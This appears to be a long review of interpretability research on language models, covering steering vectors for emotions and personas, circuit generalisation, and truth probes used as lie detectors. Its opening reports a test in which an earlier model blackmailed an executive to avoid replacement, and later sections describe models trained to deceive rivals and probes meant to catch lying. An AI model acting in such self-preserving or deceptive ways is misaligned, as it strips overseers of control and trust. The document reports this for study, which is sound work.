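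In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. In 22% of runs of one test, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Across several versions of the test, adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and adding "calm" reduced it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion vectors also change behaviour in much smaller models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

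Emotion vectors have broad effects, since the same vectors influence a model's preferences, blackmail and flattery. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors represent the feelings of the user and fictional characters as well as those of the assistant, whereas hunger is a state of the animal itself.

It is harder to show that a vector changes processing. The "desperate" vector directly makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, which is closer to adding content. A better test is whether a vector changes how the model responds to something else. The gated unit passes this test because raising c from −1 to +1 changes how much of t gets through. Mohapatra and Bassett's edit also passes, because the facts in the prompt stayed the same while their effect on the answer changed.

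There is similar evidence for personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that reflects how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the direction became strongly active for phishing. So the persona seems to change how the model evaluates a task, as well as how it expresses the result.

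### Whether any of these signals persist

Persistence is the hardest test to apply, because the text that triggers a change usually stays in the context. A worm that was warm for one second soon returns to its normal temperature, but a system prompt remains available at every token. Its influence can still fade, however. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions receive less attention as the text grows. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in long coding sessions and found that they broke formatting rules and wrote longer outputs.

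Lu and colleagues tracked models' positions along the assistant direction in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted how far that position had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). This suggests that the position depends more on the latest message than on a state that builds up gradually. If each message had pushed the model a little further from where it was, the message should have predicted the movement better.

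Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. Their evidence isn't decisive, because someone who is upset tends to send several upset messages in a row, so the latest one carries information about the earlier ones. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate the effect of the message from that of the previous position. Another of their experiments comes close to this test. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it complied with the request (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But the role instructions were still in the context, so the model could have used them again without carrying over any lasting state.

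Sofroniew and colleagues searched directly for a lasting emotional state. Their emotion vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. Some effects did carry over. After a user said that a marriage had been going well or badly, later layers still processed an identical sentence about a party differently. They then trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

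They suggest that any lasting state is either in a form their linear methods can't detect or stored in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed. Brains, by contrast, maintain a state through continuing activity and neuromodulators. On the current evidence, a model that seems anxious throughout a conversation may be repeatedly recreating the same pattern from the text.

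Steering vectors persist because researchers keep adding them at every token. Adding them, like bathing the crab's ganglion in dopamine, doesn't show whether the system produces such a signal itself.

The nearest equivalent to a lasting modulator may therefore be the text in the model's context. The model's replies become part of that context, so a reply in an unusual persona could make the next reply more likely to continue the persona, much as the self-exciting unit sustains its own activity. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones while leaving the user's messages unchanged.

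### Networks with a built-in modulator

Researchers can also build the missing m into an artificial network. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which units feed activity back to one another over time. The network learned to respond to a stimulus in one way with its normal weights and in the opposite way when they multiplied every weight by 0.5, with no difference in the input to indicate which response was required. The method also worked when they modulated only 10% of the units. By modulating nine separate groups of units, they got nine sets of behaviour from one network.

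Multiplying every weight by the same number can select a behaviour for the same reason that a change of gain gave the self-exciting unit a new function.

Tsuda and colleagues then applied intermediate doses to 29 networks trained with a factor of 9. All had learned the same two behaviours, but the factor needed to move them halfway from one to the other ranged from 2.1 to 6.5, which is another example of degeneracy. They also trained networks to match how fed flies and flies starved for two days respond to sugar, using factors of 1 and 5. At a factor of 3, which the networks had never encountered, they responded much like flies starved for one day. This is weak evidence that flies use the same mechanism, because many other mechanisms that shift smoothly between the two trained responses would give a similar result.

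How the modulator acts also matters. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (Vedovati and Ching, 2024) compared networks that received the task as a constant extra input to their neurons with networks in which the task scaled the synapses. The networks with the extra input needed up to six times as many neurons to learn the same number of tasks. Networks with both mechanisms performed best when the task signal was unclear. Adding a steering vector to a language model is more like the extra input, although gated units later in the model can turn it into a change in connection strength.

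Benjamin, Daruwalla and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Weight Manifold*, made the weights themselves a smooth function of the modulator. In the simplest version,

W(m) = (1 − m)·P₁ + m·P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are two learned sets of weights and m runs from 0 to 1. A weight that is 1 in the first set and −1 in the second would be 0.5 at m = 0.25. For recognising rotated pictures, they arranged the weights around an ellipse, so that a full turn of the picture returned them to their starting values. After training on a small share of the possible angles, this network recognised pictures at new angles better than an ordinary network that received the angle as an extra input.

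A language model is more like that ordinary network, because it receives context only as input. The result suggests that a separate modulator can help when conditions vary along a simple, known dimension. Conversations vary in many ways at once, so the advantage may not carry over to them. Benjamin and colleagues also describe tasks where their method was ineffective.

Modulation can also increase the number of stable states in a network. Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation—inspired gated associative memory networks*, studied a type of network that stores patterns and recovers them from partial cues. With the settings they used, the ordinary version fails once the number of patterns exceeds about 13% of the number of neurons. They added gates, driven by the network's own activity, that could slow or stop changes in individual neurons. When the gates were either fully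 open or fully closed, the network stayed close to a stored pattern well beyond the usual limit, with no change to the connections between neurons. How close it stayed depended on the cue, so the gates work partly by freezing the network before it drifts away, and they don't always restore the exact memory.

In all these networks, the researchers specified how the modulator acts. Tsuda and colleagues can explain a switch in behaviour with one number, the factor that multiplies the weights. A language model can also hold many behaviours in one set of weights, but its designers did not include such a number. Researchers have to find out whether a few directions in its activations switch its behaviour in the same way, and check that those directions have the same effect on prompts they didn't use to find them.

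## Whether circuits found on one set of prompts hold on others

Circuits, like directions, need to be checked on new prompts. Researchers can ask whether the same parts still matter, whether they still do the same things, and whether the circuit on its own still behaves like the full model. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as it is for the best-studied circuit in a language model.

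### The indirect-object circuit

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, including the name movers, that supplies the indirect object, "Mary", after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit seemed to follow a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

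At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads also detect the repetition, using information about the first "John" that previous-token heads have copied onto the word after it. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) use these signals to reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

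If this description is right, repeating both names should hurt GPT-2's performance, because discarding every repeated name leaves no name to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that also name Mary twice, by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and longer prompts that name her three times. With Mary named twice, GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time.

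The researchers then ran the original circuit alone, replacing all activations outside it with averages. The scores below are the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the full model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

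The full model gets worse on the new prompts but the circuit mostly doesn't, so the circuit does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The mismatch isn't just a result of dividing by a small number, because the circuit's score is almost 2 higher than the model's when Mary is named three times.

The ablation procedure caused this. Only John's name occurs twice in the original sentences, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from other words. In the new prompts, the second "Mary" should also activate these heads, but its connections to them lie outside the circuit, so the researchers had replaced them with averages. The isolated circuit could therefore detect only "John" as a repeated name, which leads to the right answer every time. One S-inhibition head attended about equally to the second "John" and the second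 "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

Nainani and colleagues also searched for a new circuit for each kind of prompt, and found all 26 heads again. The new circuits included all 110 connections from the original, plus ten for each extra "Mary", so the overlap was 92% for the shorter prompts and 85% for the longer ones. With the extra connections, faithfulness was 0.765 and 0.778, respectively.

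The same parts recurred and mostly kept their roles. The duplicate-token heads still detected repeated names, and the S-inhibition heads still suppressed the names those heads picked out. The label "S-inhibition" is too narrow, because these heads can suppress either name depending on their input, but their role is the same. The only failure was that the isolated circuit no longer matched the full model.

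It is less clear why the answer is usually "Mary" when the circuit registers both names as repeated. Two of the S-inhibition heads favour the second "John" even in the full model. One previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". The new prompts closely resemble the old ones, so the result is weak evidence about prompts with a very different structure.

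### How models compensate for ablation

Ablation can also mislead because later parts of the model respond to the damage, as the backup heads do when researchers ablate GPT-2's name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to two "negative" heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. Without the name movers, there is less to lower, so the score partly recovers. The negative heads still play the same role but receive a different input. The backup heads' response is closer to gating, because the name movers normally make them attend less to the right name, and ablating the name movers frees them to promote it.

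Self-repair also occurs outside this circuit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several families and sizes of model when they ablated single heads on the full range of training text. It happens partly because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. If removing a head shrinks the stream by a tenth, the rescaling makes everything that remains about 11% larger. Small sets of neurons also contribute, by no longer erasing a signal that they normally would.

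Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is incomplete and varies a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. This could make a circuit appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer on two prompts, and later parts make up 0.5 of the loss on one prompt and 1.8 on the other. Ablating the head lowers the score by 1.5 on the first prompt and by 0.2 on the second. A researcher who keeps only parts whose removal lowers the score by at least 1 would include the head in one circuit and not the other, although it added 2 on both prompts. Suddenly silencing part of an animal's brain can mislead researchers in a similar way.

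### Parts that recur on every task

Even when the same parts recur, they may reveal little about how the model does a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models with up to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

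When circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When circuits were made up of single MLP neurons, the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of each example's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's.

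The high figure for heads and blocks is less impressive given how few of these parts there are. The smallest of these models, Gemma-2-2B, has 234 heads and MLP blocks, 26 of them MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 23 parts, and more than 90% of the parts in this model's circuits were MLP blocks, so such a circuit probably includes most of the model's MLP blocks whatever the task. In a Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and the ones that matter could differ from task to task.

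There were exceptions. Ablating the heads and blocks that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects made no difference to accuracy. The general pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They tried sparse features in only one model, where the features behaved much like neurons.

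These figures come from a fast approximation to activation patching. A second approximation gave the same contrast between large parts and neurons, but it selected different parts. A common measure of overlap between two circuits is

overlap = parts in both circuits ÷ parts in at least one.

Two circuits of 20 parts that share 10 have an overlap of 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. These circuits may therefore reflect the method used to find them more than how the model does addition.

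### What happens when the wording changes

Any cut-off, such as the top 10%, can exaggerate small differences, because a part just above the line on one set of prompts may fall just below it on another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by giving every connection e a number:

c(e) = average change in the model's performance score when e is ablated.

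The full list of these numbers is a "soft circuit". To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the connections by c(e) in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of connections and d is the difference between a connection's two ranks. If four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one version and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the other, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between versions stays above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

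Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 versions defined by how many digits each number had. Linking versions whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different family from problems with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also differed between them, in some cases by more than 20 points. The number of families depends on the threshold, since at 0.4 there was only one, but a grouping method that needs no threshold produced similar clusters. Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits could still carry out the same algorithm.

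Changing the wording can have a larger effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts followed several templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words), which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. The template also affected the circuits for two other tasks and in a second small model.

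Whether a circuit holds on other prompts matters for anyone who wants to use it to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a milder effect of wording. They repeated circuit discovery on many sets of prompts in three models. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.561 when they drew new random samples from the same prompts without changing the wording. In their experiments, resampling therefore changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did.

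The two studies may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues averaged each connection's effect over a whole set of prompts, which can blend the circuits for several templates into one. They also didn't paraphrase prompts for verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found the sharp division. Some paraphrases may leave a circuit almost intact while others replace most of it, so an average over paraphrases isn't very informative.

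Méloux and colleagues also checked how much of the variation comes from using approximations. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of every connection on individual prompts by patching the connections one at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so for a connection with an average effect of 1, effects of 0.5 and 1.5 would be common. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The approximation therefore adds a lot of noise, but a connection's effect varies between prompts even when it is measured exactly.

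### What certified circuits guarantee

One way to make a circuit depend less on the researcher's choice of examples is to keep only the parts that a discovery method still finds when the examples change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing discovery method 1,000 times, deleting a random share of the examples each time. They certify a part as in the circuit if the fraction of runs that include it reaches a set threshold, and as out if the fraction that exclude it reaches the same threshold. The final circuit leaves out every part whose status is uncertain.

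They proved that, with 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would change if someone altered up to r examples by adding, removing or replacing them, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down.

Here τ is the required fraction of runs and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each run uses only about 1% of the examples, so the original set has to be large. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

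The guarantee protects against a few unrepresentative examples but not against a change of template. Rewording all 1,000 prompts in a set counts as 1,000 replacements, far more than 59. The guarantee also can't correct an error that the discovery method makes on every run, because that error would pass the vote.

Anani and colleagues tested their circuits on prompts unlike those used for discovery, and accuracy held up well. But a circuit can answer correctly without behaving like the full model. On a harder version of the indirect-object task with unfamiliar prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the full model 79%. That circuit may be useful to someone who wants a small network that does the task, but as an explanation of the full model, it has the same problem as the original indirect-object circuit on sentences that repeat both names.

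### The model, the method or the choice of parts

When circuits differ between prompts, the model may be using different mechanisms, the measurements may be unreliable, or researchers may be comparing the wrong kind of part.

Unreliable measurement is part of the explanation, given how much circuits change with a new sample or a different method. It doesn't explain the two groups of templates as easily, because random errors wouldn't sort circuits by template. Wu and colleagues also still found the groups when they used a method that makes circuits more consistent between samples. However, an approximation could have a consistent error that differs between templates. Self-repair could produce the same pattern if the amount of compensation depends on the template.

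Whether a circuit holds across prompts can also depend on which parts of the model are studied. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence starting "When Mary and John". GPT-2 used the same attention heads for both but completely different features. It found the answer through a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" came second, and through a feature for the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" came first. A researcher studying heads would report one circuit, while one studying features would report two. Both could be right, because the name mover heads copy whichever name other parts of the model direct them to, and only the way of directing them differs. Ge and colleagues analysed individual sentences, though,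 so it is unclear how general this result is.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether models with the same design and training data end up with the same attention heads, as one might expect if heads were the natural parts of a model. They trained 26 designs of small transformer many times from different random starting weights, and matched heads between runs by comparing which words each head attended to. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made heads more similar across runs in the deeper models and hardly affected performance.

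The residual stream was more similar between training runs than the heads were, although Bali and colleagues had to measure its similarity differently. Separately trained models may therefore compute nearly the same thing with different heads, a form of degeneracy like the one in crabs. These models have different weights, so the result doesn't show that a single model switches heads between prompts. But it is a reason to check whether the residual stream stays the same when the heads in a circuit change.

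The wording of a prompt probably affects which parts of a small model matter, but there is much less evidence that it changes the roles of those parts. Most of these studies measured only how important each part was. In the indirect-object circuit, where researchers also checked what the heads did, the roles mostly stayed the same. Two circuits with almost no parts in common look more like gating than a change of roles, with the wording determining which circuit the model uses. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, which might have more alternative circuits or might reuse the same ones more consistently.

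Researchers could separate the three explanations by comparing two phrasings of the same task in one model. They would first measure effects exactly, on many samples of prompts, to learn how much circuits from different samples overlap when the phrasing is the same. If circuits for different phrasings overlap just as much, the apparent differences were noise.

If the circuits overlap less, the researchers would ablate each phrasing's circuit on both kinds of prompt, while holding later parts of the model at their normal values to prevent self-repair. If the mechanisms are separate, ablating each circuit should mainly impair performance on the phrasing it came from.

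Damage of that kind could still occur if different heads pass on the same information, so the last step would be to swap the information itself. The researchers would take the activations that indicate "John is the repeated name" from a prompt in one phrasing and copy them into a prompt that uses the other phrasing and repeats Mary instead. If the answer changes from "John" to "Mary", the model uses the same information in the same form for both phrasings, and comparing heads was misleading. If the swap works within each phrasing but not between them, the model probably uses different mechanisms. The swap might also fail in early layers and succeed in later ones, which would mean that the model starts with a different mechanism for each phrasing and finishes with a shared one.

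## Whether internal directions keep their meaning during a conversation

Directions in a model's activations are stronger evidence of role change than circuits are, and truth is the concept researchers have studied most. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates true answers from false ones in short prompts. If the same direction separates them the other way round later in a conversation, the static explanation that it is "the truth direction" has failed.

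*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals of this kind, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The meaning of these reversals is still in dispute.

### How to find a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues started with yes/no questions that have clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They balanced the set so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. This let them see how the model represents both right and wrong answers, including those it would never give.

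They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each answer a score

φ = w·h + b

and converts it into a probability of being factual, sigmoid(φ). Here h is the activation, w is the direction and b is a constant. They fitted w and b on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest. To summarise how well the direction separates a set of questions, they added up

margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)].

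If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that wrong answers now score higher than right ones on average. Since w and b stay fixed, only a change in the activations can cause this reversal.

### From opposite day to a conversation about chakras

The simplest test was a short "opposite day" prompt that asked for the opposite of every real answer and included two examples, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. By the end of the prompt, the margin for new science questions was negative. A direction for ethics also reversed. Both results recurred, with more noise, in another model, Qwen3 14B.

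A simple explanation could be that a direction fitted in ordinary contexts tracks whichever answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually the true one because developers train models to answer factually. On opposite day the model is supposed to give the false answer, and Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data and still labelled the true answers as factual. The retrained probe had to separate true from false whether or not the model was supposed to tell the truth.

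The researchers tested this probe on two conversations. One was a published exchange with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but they replayed the text as if it had.

The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra result is more convincing because people disagree about the right answers to some of the consciousness questions.

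The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, the model criticised its earlier replies in one more exchange, which undid part of the change.

Fiction had much less effect. When the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request, the margin hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more. So speaking as someone who holds false beliefs seems to affect the model more than just having false statements in the context. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma behaved like the larger one, though less strongly, and a 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

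Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering. They needed a different direction for this, fitted just before the answer, because an activation recorded at the answer comes too late to affect it. Adding this direction made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier text, but made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. Its effect stayed much the same in the consciousness conversation. A direction's effect on behaviour can therefore reverse, but this experiment doesn't show that the model uses the direction whose margin flipped.

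### Did the direction change, or did it never mean truth?

The direction may have represented truth at first and something else later, which would be role change. Or it may always have tracked what the model's current role would assert rather than truth, in which case only the input has changed. A helpful assistant mostly asserts true things, so in ordinary prompts nobody could tell the two explanations apart.

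A small example shows how the alternative would work. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let r be +1 for an answer the current role would give and −1 for one it wouldn't, and suppose the probe's score is

φ = 0.3t + 0.7r.

In ordinary prompts t and r are equal, so true answers score 1, false answers score −1, and each question adds 2 to the margin. In a conversation where the role is wrong about chakras, the same formula gives the true answer 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the false one 0.4, so each chakra question subtracts 0.8 from the margin. Questions about sound in a vacuum still add 2. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern.

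The two explanations make different predictions. If the direction tracks what the role would assert, its score should follow the model's answers in every context, and training the probe on cases where truth and assertion differ should fix the problem. If directions change meaning, truth should still be readable in each context, but along a different direction, so no single probe should work in all of them.

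*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's low score can be misleading. In a simple game, a model had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The study scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guesswork and 0 is a complete reversal. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, as if the model had hidden the truth, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples and may only have read a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the bit outright. Even so, the first probe's low score didn't mean that the information had gone.

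The same ambiguity could explain how political roles change probe readings. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on uncontroversial statements without any role, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For disputed claims that liberals tend to accept, one probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no role, 98% with the liberal role and below 50% with the conservative one. Accuracy on ordinary facts mostly stayed high. Even in the conservative role, the model rarely denied climate change, and the probes still rated many such denials as untrue, which is expected if they track what the role would say.

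But this can't be the whole explanation of the flip in Gemma. On opposite day the model asserts falsehoods, and the researchers had trained the second probe to classify these as false. That probe still reversed in the chakra conversation. The margin also didn't always change with the answers. After the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for general facts shrank, although accuracy on them stayed at about 95%.

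A modified version of the alternative fits better, in which the direction tracks what the current role believes, meaning how it would answer sincerely. Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and says the reverse, so their belief still matches the facts, whereas a sincere believer in chakras is wrong about the facts. Training on opposite day would therefore separate truth from what the role says, but not from what it believes. An experiment in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lends this some support. Moving a premise along such a direction partly moved related statements too, as expected if the direction marked what the model treats as true in that context.

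### Probes trained across contexts

If that is right, even a probe trained on deliberately false answers should fail when the model plays someone with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They put both true and false answers after the same role instruction, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instruction.

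Many earlier probes did badly. One reads the activations at the model's reply to "Did you lie?" On Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 once the instruction no longer revealed the answer. The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. This probe scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues found the reversals. A similar probe trained without the forced wrong answers scored 0.67 on Gemma. The new probe also passed a test in which a character privately held a false belief about arithmetic but was free to answer either way.

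This is good evidence that one direction can keep tracking the facts across many roles. It is also evidence against both the modified alternative and a general change of meaning. The probe performed worst in fictional worlds, scoring 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma.

The difference from the chakra result may lie in how the role began. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line instruction and a single question, which a model may treat as a request to perform, much like opposite day. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached a similar view in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the identity in every test, but its truth scores changed little overall, although false claims that a figure would have accepted scored higher than false claims the figure would have rejected. A long conversation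 might have a larger effect, but von Klinski and colleagues left that to future work. The studies also read activations at different tokens and used different questions, which could also explain the difference.

Evidence also suggests that truth directions themselves vary with context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) subtracted a model's activations before a false completion from those before a true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, then compared the two resulting vectors. The vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Some of the difference between the vectors may be unrelated to truth, because the completions also differed in whether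 the model had to support or refute the statement.

Jayabahu's game provides a cleaner example. When the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two numbers, a direction fitted on the version that stated the bit scored as low as 0.28. A new probe scored 1.000, so the information was still present, but along a different direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that explicit instructions to judge truth changed the direction a probe learned, and that questions requiring the model to count through a list could reduce a probe to chance accuracy. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found stable truth directions only in more capable models.

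Fitting a new probe in each context is risky because the probe may change when the model hasn't. Jayabahu compared a refitted probe with a fixed one on the same trials of an instructed Llama model. Both were perfect on truthful examples, but on deceptive ones the refitted probe scored 0.08 and the fixed probe scored 0.99.

Most of the reported flips probably come from probes that never isolated truth. The chakra conversation is the main exception, because the usual remedy had already failed there. To test whether the truth direction moves, researchers could train one probe on many long conversations in which the model takes on mistaken roles, then test it on new topics and roles. If that probe works, a stable truth direction existed and the earlier probe missed it. If only probes fitted separately to each conversation work, the truth direction moves. If those also fail, the model may no longer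 represent the facts linearly.

### Where the comparison with worm neurons fails

A flipped margin resembles the change in worm neurons that encode behaviour differently after a pulse of heat. In both cases, a relationship fitted in one condition stops holding in another, and researchers can't identify the cause from that failure alone.

A neuron exists whether or not anyone fits a model to it, and researchers can find it again in another worm. MIT News reports that the neurons that change their encoding are reliably similar across animals and well connected with one another. A factuality direction is only the result of a fit, so when it fails, researchers can always say that they chose the wrong direction and look for a better one. They can't explain away a change in a neuron's encoding like this, because they are still measuring the same neuron.

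Another difference is that the worm's state outlasts its trigger, whereas Gemma's margin reversed from one message to the next when the speaker changed sides.

### What is at stake for lie detectors

Developers would like to use probes to warn them when a model says something false or tries to deceive someone. A direction that tracks the role's beliefs would help only with detecting deception. It could detect a character who knows the truth and lies, but it would miss one who believes the dangerous medical advice it gives. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this gap by defining a lie as anything that contradicts what the default assistant would say, since the user is exposed to the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it.

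Training on more varied contexts helps, but nobody knows which contexts are enough. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 on true and false answers under the same role. The remedy in Jayabahu's game also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer won't have if nobody has caught the model doing it.

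The direction a probe uses to read the truth accurately may still be a poor way to control what the model says. In one of Jayabahu's deceptive models, adding the direction from the accurate probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Features that should mean the same at every token

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers most often use to find features, face a related problem. A sparse autoencoder describes the activation xₜ at each token t as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary D. Training minimises

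Σₜ [ |xₜ − D·zₜ|² + λ·R(zₜ) ],

where zₜ lists how active each feature is, R penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that this adds up a separate penalty for every token. Mathematically, that amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the others, and that the number needed stays about the same throughout a text.

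Neither assumption held in the models they examined. Activations varied in more ways as a text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation at a given token. Lubana and colleagues proved that when activations vary in at least as many ways as there are features allowed, an accurate autoencoder must assign different sets of features to some nearly identical activations. A gradual change in the model could then look like one feature switching off and another switching on, which a researcher might mistake for gating.

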